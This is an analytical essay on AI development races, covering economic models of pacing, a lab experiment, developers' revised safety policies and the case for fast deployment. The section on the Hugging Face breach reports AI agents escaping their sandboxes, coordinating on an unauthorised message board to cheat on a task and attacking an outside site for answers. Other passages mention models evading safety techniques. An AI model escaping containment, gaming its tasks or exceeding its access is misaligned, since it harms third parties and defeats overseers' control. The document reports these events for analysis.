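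In the example, each year of secrecy gives the cheat a lasting lead of 0.6 units. The more strongly the firms preferred pacing to begin with, the more secrecy they can tolerate. At a hazard of 5%, pacing holds as long as cheating stays secret for no more than about twelve and a half years. The limit is 2.2 years at 3.5% and five months at 3.1%. Above the upper cutoff, pacing holds however long the secrecy lasts. These limits shrink if the industry moves faster. If every rate in the example were ten times as high, the 2.2-year limit would fall to less than three months.

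Hidden models are therefore most damaging where restraint was already fragile. The paper may also understate the problem, because it assumes that hidden models neither help with research nor endanger anyone until the firm deploys them. The Hugging Face breach, which involved an internal prototype, shows that models can be dangerous before deployment. A developer could reassure its rivals by committing to reveal internal progress early, perhaps through an outside evaluator.

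### How far a race goes before it stops

In the July model in *Racing to Ruin*, each firm's technology advances at the same speed until the firm stops for good. All the hazard is what Gan calls step hazard, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep their profits.

A firm continues while the proportional gain in profit from a little more technology exceeds the hazard rate. Fudenberg and Koh use this rule to set limits on how far the frontier goes when each firm can immediately see the other stop. The upper limit is the point where a firm would stop even if it believed, too optimistically, that its rival was about to stop. A firm that reaches this point can stop safely because its rival will see it stop, have nothing to gain from continuing alone, and stop too. The lower limit is the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced from its starting point.

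In one example in the paper, an extra unit of technology raises the value of a firm's market by 30% and also wins customers from its rival. When the two firms are level, the total gain is 80%. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by about half with each unit. This puts the lower limit at 1.9 units and the upper limit at 3.5, where the hazard has reached 0.8. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate, both firms stop at the upper limit.

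By that point, though, the chance that disaster has already struck is 78%. If the firms could bind themselves to stop together, they would stop after 1 unit, when the hazard reached 0.3, because taking customers from each other doesn't benefit them as a pair. The chance of disaster by then would be 22%. So rational rivals with perfect information can end a race voluntarily, but far too late even by their own standards.

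The stopping rule also depends on the danger ending when development does. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if the finished technology carried a permanent hazard, firms would respond to the hazard's rate of increase rather than its level. A severe but constant hazard would never stop the race, since firms could not escape it by stopping. In the September model, existing systems stay dangerous, and firms have a reason to wait only because the safety threshold is catching up.

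### Slow news and distrust

Now suppose that news of a stop takes time to arrive. Until it does, a firm that stops first loses customers to its rival, which keeps advancing and prolongs the hazard. If the average delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, although stopping together remains one. With faster news, every race ends eventually, but each firm would like the other to stop first, so both keep racing for a while. When news is fast enough, the amount by which they are expected to overshoot the previous upper limit is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

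The critical delay can be much longer than the expected time to disaster. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, racing leads to disaster after one year on average (the paper leaves the unit of time open), yet racing forever is an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. Because disaster is so close, a firm gives up little by stopping, so a 1-in-16 chance that the news will arrive before the disaster is enough to make stopping worthwhile.

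Distrust does more harm than delay. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm may be "crazy", meaning that it will never stop whatever happens. With an average delay of two years in the same case, the outcome depends as follows on the probability that each firm gives to its rival being rational:

- Below about 9%, both firms race in every equilibrium until disaster strikes.
- Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may stop at once or race forever, depending on what they expect of each other.
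- Above 17%, stopping first becomes worthwhile. At 50%, the probability that two rational firms race forever is below 5%.

Faster detection can make a race more likely before it makes one less likely. Suppose both firms plan to stop today, but each could cheat by racing on until it sees that the other has stopped. If detection takes years, cheating adds years of danger, so a firm that has some trust in its rival would rather stop. If detection takes only a year, cheating adds less danger, and both firms prefer to wait for proof. Since neither can provide that proof without stopping, both keep racing. If detection takes a month or two, a firm can risk stopping first, because a rational rival will follow almost immediately.

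If a firm thinks its rival has an 8% chance of being rational, the two can stop together when the average delay is longer than about 28 months. Between 7 and 28 months, every equilibrium ends in ruin. Below 7 months, a firm does better by stopping first.

In the case above, this reversal affects only firms whose trust lies between about 7% and 12%. If the hazard is 0.55 a year instead of 1, firms need much more trust to stop together, and the affected range rises to between about 53% and 57%. Outside these ranges, faster detection either helps or makes no difference. The result is therefore more a reason to avoid half-measures in monitoring than a reason to avoid monitoring.

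### Knowing a rival's strength and seeing it stop

This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams may take more risk when they know one another's capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reworks the model behind that finding and resolves part of the conflict. In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins, while in the new version it only has a better chance, and a number called decisiveness sets how much better. If two equally capable teams take full precautions and one then drops a tenth of them, that team's chance of winning rises from 50% to 52% at a decisiveness of 1, and to 73% at a decisiveness of 10.

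Learning a rival's capability then has two opposite effects. Teams that discover they are far apart feel less pressure to cut precautions, because the stronger team will probably win anyway. Teams that discover they are close cut their precautions to get ahead. This second effect is stronger when decisiveness is high, which makes public knowledge more dangerous than private knowledge. Public knowledge is safer when decisiveness is low. With the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues use in their main illustration, the switch happens at a decisiveness of 6, where dropping a tenth of its precautions raises a team's chance of winning to about 65%.

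The paper illustrates the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The authors chose this example to fit their theory, so it does not test it. But it shows how a false belief about a rival's strength can drive a race that accurate information might have prevented.

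The decisiveness of races between AI companies is hard to judge. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one, which seems to describe how developers now build each new model from the last. But rivals copy the leader's advances within months, which suggests lower decisiveness. If AI races are decisive, publishing exact capability scores could make evenly matched developers more reckless.

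The rest of the conflict comes from what the players can do with the information. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, as in Armstrong and colleagues', each side chooses its precautions once. It can use information about a rival's strength to judge how hard it must push to win, but it can't reward restraint or respond to a breach. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm keeps watching its rival and can change course. Each firm knows the other will see whether it has stopped or sped up, which gives both a reason to hold back. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that information plays a different role if the sides can make agreements and base their behaviour on each other's.

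A snapshot of capability is thus riskier than a continuous record of what each developer is doing. In practice the two overlap, because anyone who tracks a rival's capability every week knows both its pace and its position. An outside evaluator might be able to separate them by confirming that a developer had kept to a limit without publishing how capable its models were.

### Races in which players copy each other

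The firms in the economists' models calculate perfectly. In another group of models, developers imitate whatever has been working for others. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, simulate a population of developers with three strategies. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are conditionally safe, which means they start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Unsafe developers move s times as fast as safe ones but may lose everything in a disaster. Strategies that earn more spread through the population.

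When the prize is close, it matters far more than anything earned on the way. A population of unsafe developers wins prizes s times as often as a safe one but keeps them only if it avoids disaster, so safety is better for everyone when the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so safety spreads only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5), these thresholds are 33% and 78%. At any risk between the two thresholds, developers learn to be unsafe even though they would all do better if they were safe.

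Conditional safety helps only when the race is long enough for a developer to respond to a rival's unsafe behaviour. In a short race, the unsafe developer's first move already gives it a winning lead. At a 75% risk, the unsafe strategy makes up 81% of the population in a short race and 20% or less in a very long one. In the long race, conditional safety does better than unconditional safety when monitoring is poor, because it at least stops a careful developer from losing round after round.

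*Cooperating against Catastrophe* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Reciprocal restraint works only if developers have time to respond to each other, and they lose that time when a rival hides a model or the race is nearly over. Han and colleagues add that announcing the imminent arrival of powerful AI may itself speed up the race and reduce precautions. This is awkward for developers who argue for pacing on the grounds that they are close to automating their own research.

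### People in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested people in a race of this kind. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2. A winner who had played Unsafe could then suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

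The researchers had preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but the final analysis found almost no difference. Across 338 people and 2,888 decisions from the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time at 60% and 56.4% at 90%, a standardised difference (Cohen's d) of 0.03, where 0.2 is conventionally small. A separate test of each participant's appetite for risk did not predict their choices either.

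The pay-offs may explain the first of these results. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe expects 59 points. A single Unsafe choice wins the race and raises the expected score to 103 points when the maximum risk is 60%, and to 99 when it is 90%. Because the gain was so large in both groups, the experiment had little chance of showing whether danger deters people.

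Players in the 10% group chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, more often than players in the other groups (standardised differences of 0.34 and 0.32). But the researchers added this group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. Once the analysis controls for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between groups are no longer statistically significant.

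In analyses that the researchers had not planned, players whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had 1.8 to 2.4 times the odds of choosing it themselves, depending on the statistical model. At the upper figure, a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe would move to about 70%. In the model that the researchers had registered in advance, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The direction of the effect is consistent and fits earlier experiments in which people repay cooperation and betrayal in kind, but its size is uncertain.

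The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, a barely significant result. In a simpler analysis across all rounds, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, perhaps because playing Unsafe is how people get ahead. Theory does not settle the question either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a competitor who is behind may hold back from a risky technology when rivalry is moderate.

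To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han add a fourth strategy to the evolutionary model, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival. The model reproduces the broad pattern across the three groups. However, it fits best when success has very little influence on which strategies spread and players often switch at random, so the fit provides little evidence about whether competitive pressure produced the behaviour.

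An experiment like this can show that ordinary people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, even when nobody has told them to and the prize is £2. This makes it harder to blame racing entirely on reckless executives or greedy investors. The experiment cannot show how strongly a company would react, because a company has a board, lawyers and months to think, and it seldom sees a rival's safety choices as plainly as these players did. The setback in the experiment also hurt only the winner, so players had no reason to fear a rival's carelessness except that it might help the rival win. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, developers hold back because a disaster would ruin both sides. Testing that idea would take a game in which either player's risks could end the race for both, and each player saw the other's choices only after a delay.

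## How competition has affected developers' own release conditions

If the models are right, a developer's promise to hold back should be weakest when a careless rival is close behind. Developers have made such promises since 2018 and revised them several times, so the prediction can be compared with what they wrote and did.

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains one of the earliest release conditions that a developer set for itself. OpenAI feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

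In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a promise like this would remove the stronger team's reason for cutting precautions. If the weaker team reliably gave up and helped, the stronger team could take every precaution and still win. For the two teams with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to zero.

OpenAI's version was much less reliable. It left the details to case-by-case agreements and named no outsider to judge which projects were value-aligned. The same charter also committed OpenAI to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that advocacy alone would not be enough. A company that believes it must stay at the cutting edge will seldom judge a rival to be both far enough ahead and good enough to deserve its help.

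Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's new principles no longer included the promise. Altman had written that month that artificial general intelligence has a "ring of power" to it, and that the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. Sharing may be a good way to address the concentration of power, but it does not address haste. Three months later, the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, so OpenAI dropped its promise at about the time it might have started to matter.

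### Thresholds and competitor clauses

The next kind of promise depended on what a model could do, regardless of which developer was ahead. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A developer names a dangerous capability in advance, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. It tests its models for that capability and commits to stronger safeguards once a model has it. A developer first piloted such a policy in September 2023, the month Anthropic published its own. METR later counted twelve developers with such policies.

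The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model under its ordinary safeguards if the model was far enough from the thresholds. Once a model had passed a threshold, the policy required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, and another round of testing to confirm that they were enough.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy. It wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, on the conditions that it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. The conditions limit the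 clause, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them, and it does so when a rival's product is taking its customers.

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as the result of more than two years' experience with the old one. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a more specific reason, a "collective action problem". The old policy committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that if it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. So it separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

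People disagreed about how firm the old commitment had been. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that if Anthropic had always meant its promise to depend on rivals, it could have written that down. The commenter thought Anthropic had clearly presented the policy as unconditional, which made the change massive.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that meet its threshold for automating AI research. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will wait until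 its own precautions are as good as theirs.

Anthropic must wait if it finishes such a model while its nearest rival is two years behind. If the rival is two months behind and very careful, and nobody else is close, Anthropic must at least match the rival's precautions. If the rival is equally close but careless, neither promise applies. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases its promises do not cover, but it has left itself free to choose in exactly the case described in the racing models.

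Google DeepMind's policy is closer to an ordinary approval procedure. Its *Frontier Safety Framework*, last updated in April 2026, is a set of protocols built around capability levels. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports in its summary *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* that an internal body must approve a safety case before any model is broadly deployed. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The summary adds that Google DeepMind expects the full benefit of its security measures only if the rest of the industry adopts them too.

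| Policy | Main condition | How rivals affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Keep existing weapons safeguards or improve them, and publish an assessment of whether benefits justify the risks | Promises to delay apply if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all close rivals are careful |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Stronger safeguards for models that cross a risk threshold | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
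| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | An internal body approves a safety case before broad deployment | Security measures work fully only if others adopt them |

If Anthropic uses its new freedom to go ahead largely because rivals' systems already pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to govern the company, must both approve. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

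Anthropic's stated reason for its rewrite is about as direct as evidence of competitive pressure gets, but it concerns pressure that Anthropic expected. The company writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". This resembles the middle region in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm races because it expects its rival to race. The reason also makes Anthropic look good, and a company that simply found its old promise too expensive would have a strong incentive to blame its competitors.

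In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, nevertheless sides with Anthropic on one point. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. But it worries that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

### Anthropic meets its threshold

Anthropic's new policy faced its first serious test in November 2026, over the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic meets this threshold if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely.

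Anthropic defines doubling as making two years' progress in one. If better hardware and better algorithms together normally multiply the effective computing power behind a model by 9 in a year, doubling the pace would multiply it by 81. This is a higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice as much work doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress. Anthropic reworked the definition in April and again in July, when it specified that AI speeding up research would not meet the threshold if other factors held the overall pace steady. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

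Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced what happened next through successive drafts of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 9 November, it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although it was uncertain. The next day, it announced that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and by how it expected later models to perform.

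Relying on expectations is sensible here because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research that caused it is months old. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see it, and Zinner points out that Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR, which had seen confidential data, thought that Anthropic's earlier public report had understated the acceleration.

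Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to a programme of work that includes ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment. The company will keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including threats from its own models. It also aims to be better at finding jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes combined. It must send its reports on this work to at least one independent expert.

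None of these duties requires waiting. Anthropic recommends a much more demanding standard for the whole industry, under which a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that nobody could use its models to cause a catastrophe. That includes people with a government's backing, people who steal the models, and the developer's own staff, up to the chief executive. The argument should also address the possibility that the models themselves have dangerous goals. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard before it continues.

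When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it wrote only that it was "evaluating the implications". Twenty days later it announced the delays to training, internal use and release described earlier. These appear to go beyond what its policy required, unless it had privately concluded that it was clearly ahead. When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, the page still listed the July edition as current. Anthropic therefore did hold back, but mostly in ways its written rules didn't require, which makes the delays easy to cut short.

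### The breach at Hugging Face

The breach that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 is the best-documented case of a frontier developer losing control of its own models, and people on all sides of the debate cite it.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on its AI agents' breach of Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, both independent research groups, published a 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had been evaluating the agents, each in its own sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from other systems. The agents found a way to communicate through an unauthorised shared message board. According to Jackson and Ford's summary of the investigators' findings in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026), about 1,200 agents collaborated on the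 board to try to cheat on their assigned task, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to obtain the answers.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to the unreleased internal prototype, so the relevant conditions were those on testing and internal use.

Jackson and Ford report that OpenAI missed several chances to spot the activity, and that an internal team had observed an agent using a message board as early as late May. Haste may have contributed, since a company with more time might have followed that up, but people also overlook warnings when they are not rushed, especially warnings of something they have never seen.

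This second explanation has some support. One of the investigators, in a personal account titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a "major warning shot". If it surprised someone who investigates AI behaviour professionally, an engineer in May might well have taken a few odd messages for a curiosity. But novelty is a weaker excuse for the following weeks, because by then at least one team had seen part of the pattern.

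Poor practice explains some of it too. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI's changes included stronger monitoring throughout development, earlier alignment and security safeguards, and more computing power for studying how its systems reason and act. OpenAI described the changes as part of a broader tightening, not simply a response to the breach. None of the listed changes required a scientific breakthrough, so OpenAI could presumably have made at least some of them sooner. The delay would bear on racing if OpenAI held off to save time, rather than because nobody thought the changes were necessary.

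Axios also notes that Anthropic later found its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. Similar failures at two companies make it less likely that OpenAI was uniquely careless. But both companies were racing and using new kinds of agents, so the comparison can't separate the effects of haste from those of new technology.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was not designed to determine whether haste contributed to the breach. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, studying how the models behaved. To show that haste was a cause, someone would need to examine the company's decisions, such as whether an employee asked in May for time to investigate and whether a manager refused because of a deadline. Without such evidence, the breach shows that a leading developer's controls were inadequate,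 but not how much competition contributed.

### Developers that slowed down anyway

OpenAI's response is some of the best evidence that a developer in a race can stop. Axios reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, for two weeks on models intended for deployment. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. In mid-August, a significant number of research jobs involving its forthcoming Astra system or cybersecurity were still paused until they could meet a tougher security standard.

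OpenAI made these real sacrifices without a promise that anyone else would do the same. Altman connected the pause to the breach, but OpenAI first told Axios that it was pausing some work because Astra might have reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities. If the threshold caused the pause, then a condition that OpenAI had written in advance worked under competitive pressure. If the breach caused it, the pause shows only that a developer will stop after a public accident. Both may have contributed.

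Even then, OpenAI was thinking about its rivals. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency" and of preparing for similar development outside the company. OpenAI also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached the framework's critical levels. In May, OpenAI (2026) had called the framework the foundation of its approach to severe risks. Changing a rule just as it starts to apply can be a sensible response to new information or a way to escape the rule, and the revised framework should make it easier to tell which.

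Anthropic has also limited releases. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos-class models while expecting rivals to match them soon. Rivals catching up would limit how long the restriction is useful, so defenders have a reason to use the time well.

The racing models allow for pauses like these. A frightening accident or test result raises a developer's estimate of the danger, so a short delay can then meet Gan's threshold for delaying during a race. The models make it unlikely that one company will pause for long while its rivals continue, and none of these cases is an example of that so far.

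### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus shows why a long pause would be hard. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company had $895.4 billion of commitments to buy computing power and took in $17 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. The payments will presumably be spread over many years, but the company is still counting on revenue growth, which requires customers to keep finding new models worth paying for.

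Customers notice quickly when a rival has something better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% over the quarter, which is slow for the company, and attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and partly to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the previous one, because it bought $5 billion of short-term computing power.

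Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's core plan as having AI improve AI, and says the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Anthropic announced delays a month later, so the claim about slowing down was too strong, although six weeks is a small exception.

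The same prospectus contains warnings that would normally be reasons for caution. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It warned that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and could undermine that work if they misbehave. It added that models are getting better at evading some safety techniques, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline. A prospectus has to list risks, and lawyers prefer to list too many. Still, Anthropic depends on building the next version of a product that it describes as this dangerous.

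### Telling competition apart from other causes

Developers would have revised their policies even without rivals. Anthropic, for instance, gave plausible reasons unrelated to competition when it relaxed its testing schedule and dropped some precise testing rules in October 2024. It said that testing every three months had made its teams favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to support the precise rules.

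Which promises developers keep can help show whether they changed their release conditions because of competition or because they learned more. If they were only learning, they should strengthen some rules and relax others, regardless of how much the rules slow them down. If competition is the cause, the promises that slow them down should weaken first. Anthropic's changelog fits the second pattern fairly well. The company has given up its broadest promise to hold back until its own safeguards are adequate, while adding regular risk reports, an outside review of some of them, and public notice when it removes material from them. Promises to report are useful, but they rarely make a developer fall behind its competitors.

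Google DeepMind's record shows that racing does not weaken every safeguard. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, finds that the April 2026 update raised the security standard for misuse risks, with new measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups. It also finds the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgment. Better security costs money and can slow researchers down, but a developer also has a commercial reason to stop others from stealing its models.

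The timing of changes to release conditions would be better evidence of whether competition drives them. If it does, developers should relax their conditions soon after a rival catches up and tighten them when their lead grows. Three companies with a handful of revisions each are too few to test this, particularly since all three were learning about the same new technology at the same time. A rule that bound all developers equally would provide a cleaner test. Anthropic says it would meet a stricter standard if its competitors did, so if it resisted such a rule, competition would no longer explain its reluctance.

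Evidence of how companies make release decisions internally could reveal more about the effects of competition than any comparison of their published policies. Embedded evaluators may be able to see who asked for a delay, what the company would have lost by waiting, and why someone refused the request. That information would show whether a developer shortened its tests because it had learned they were unnecessary or because a competitor was about to launch.

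## The case for deploying quickly

A developer may have a better reason to shorten its tests than fear of its rivals, because every month of waiting postpones whatever good the system would do. Amodei, who now wants the industry to slow down, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If that forecast is roughly right, people will die because conditions delayed deployment, and anyone who demands those conditions has to explain why the added safety justifies the delay.

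### What a month of waiting costs

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who is already dying. Other writers had compared it to Russian roulette, which a person can safely refuse to play. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them, including old age.

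Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would hold their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%. That limit depends heavily on superintelligence curing ageing. If it added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

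The more useful question is how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. Suppose the risk today is 20%. In Bostrom's model everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying in any year, or about 0.21% a month, and anyone who dies during a month's delay loses an 80% chance of a very long life. So the month is worth waiting if safety work lowers the risk by at least 0.16 percentage points. More generally, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to

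(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + ρ + r)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, ρ is the rate at which people discount future years, and r is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. The table applies this formula to a risk of 20% that safety work cuts by a tenth each year, which is about 0.18 points in the first month.

| Whose interests count | Monthly fall in risk needed to justify waiting | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
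|---|---|---|---|
| Average person, 40 years left | 0.161 points | 18.6% | 8 months |
| The same person, discounting future years at 3% | 0.111 points | 15.1% | 2.6 years |
| Someone with 60 years left | 0.105 points | 13.1% | 4 years |
| Someone with 10 years left | 0.661 points | 48% | None |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it shrinks the value of distant centuries more than the value of the next few decades. But if life after the launch would be much better than life now, discounting can shorten the wait, because impatient people want the better life sooner. Bostrom adds that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so giving priority to the worst-off would shorten the wait.

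The pace of safety work matters even more. For the average person in the first row, waiting would be pointless if researchers removed only 1% of the risk each year. The best wait would be 2.6 years if they halved the risk each year, and 15 months if they cut it by nine-tenths each year.

One of Bostrom's simplifications makes delay look more harmful than it is. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.76% of the world's population a year and less than a third of the 2.5% in the model. A constant rate of 2.5% gives the right average lifespan, but it makes a child as likely to die this year as a pensioner, so far too many deaths fall in the near future. With realistic death rates, a month's delay has to remove only about 0.04 percentage points of risk to be worthwhile, and the best wait in the first row grows from eight months to roughly ten years.

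The larger dispute is over whose lives count. Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. Future generations lose very little from a month's delay and everything from extinction, so if they count equally, almost any reduction in risk is worth waiting for. Bostrom made that case in 2003. According to an opening note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he left this perspective out for length. In the discussion of the paper, he says he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct view, all things considered. He also replies to critics there that voters and governments usually care about even fewer people.

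In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration abhorrent. Haggstrom, who is 58, fears dying in an AI catastrophe before 65. According to the table, a 58-year-old should be more impatient than most, so Haggstrom presumably thinks the risk is much higher than 20%. People who accept the same formula can still disagree completely about the launch date if they estimate the risk differently.

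### A pause at the end

In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for between a few months and a few years before full deployment, which is less hasty than the surgery comparison suggests. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause helps because safety researchers can study the real system directly and use it in their work, while before it exists they can only study weaker ones. Bostrom expects rapid safety progress for the first weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that.

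Tests make the pause more valuable. In one version of the model, the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, which average 50%, and the chance that a system fails a test equals its risk. Passing one test immediately would lower the expected risk to about 20%, and failing it would raise the expected risk to about 80%. A developer that acts on the results can launch early if the system looks safe and keep working if it does not. This supports setting a release condition, provided the developer obeys it.

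Racing makes it harder to follow Bostrom's advice to move quickly and then pause. He favors having the leading developer use its lead to take extra precautions, since this needs no regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he notes that leads are now only a few months long, and his advice to move quickly encourages the haste that keeps them short. The pause also carries some risk, because researchers inside the company would be using the most powerful system ever built.

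### Time spent at a dangerous level

Delay could also make extinction more likely. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) study technology in general and start from state hazard, the danger of living with what already exists. Suppose the world has to pass through a stage with a 1% yearly hazard before it reaches safety. The chance of disaster is 39% if that takes 50 years, but 22% if progress is twice as fast and it takes 25. If progress stops halfway, the hazard continues until disaster is almost certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. Life might be safer at first, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one of the standoffs would end in disaster.

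They also give a reason to expect a safer stage. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Faster growth makes this happen sooner.

The argument fails if safety improves with time rather than with technology. In the paper's example, the hazard at time t is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², where the divisor represents policies and tools that improve independently of technology. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard adds up to 2 over all time, and humanity has a 14% chance of surviving. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and survival is impossible. The safety threshold in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also rises with time rather than with technology.

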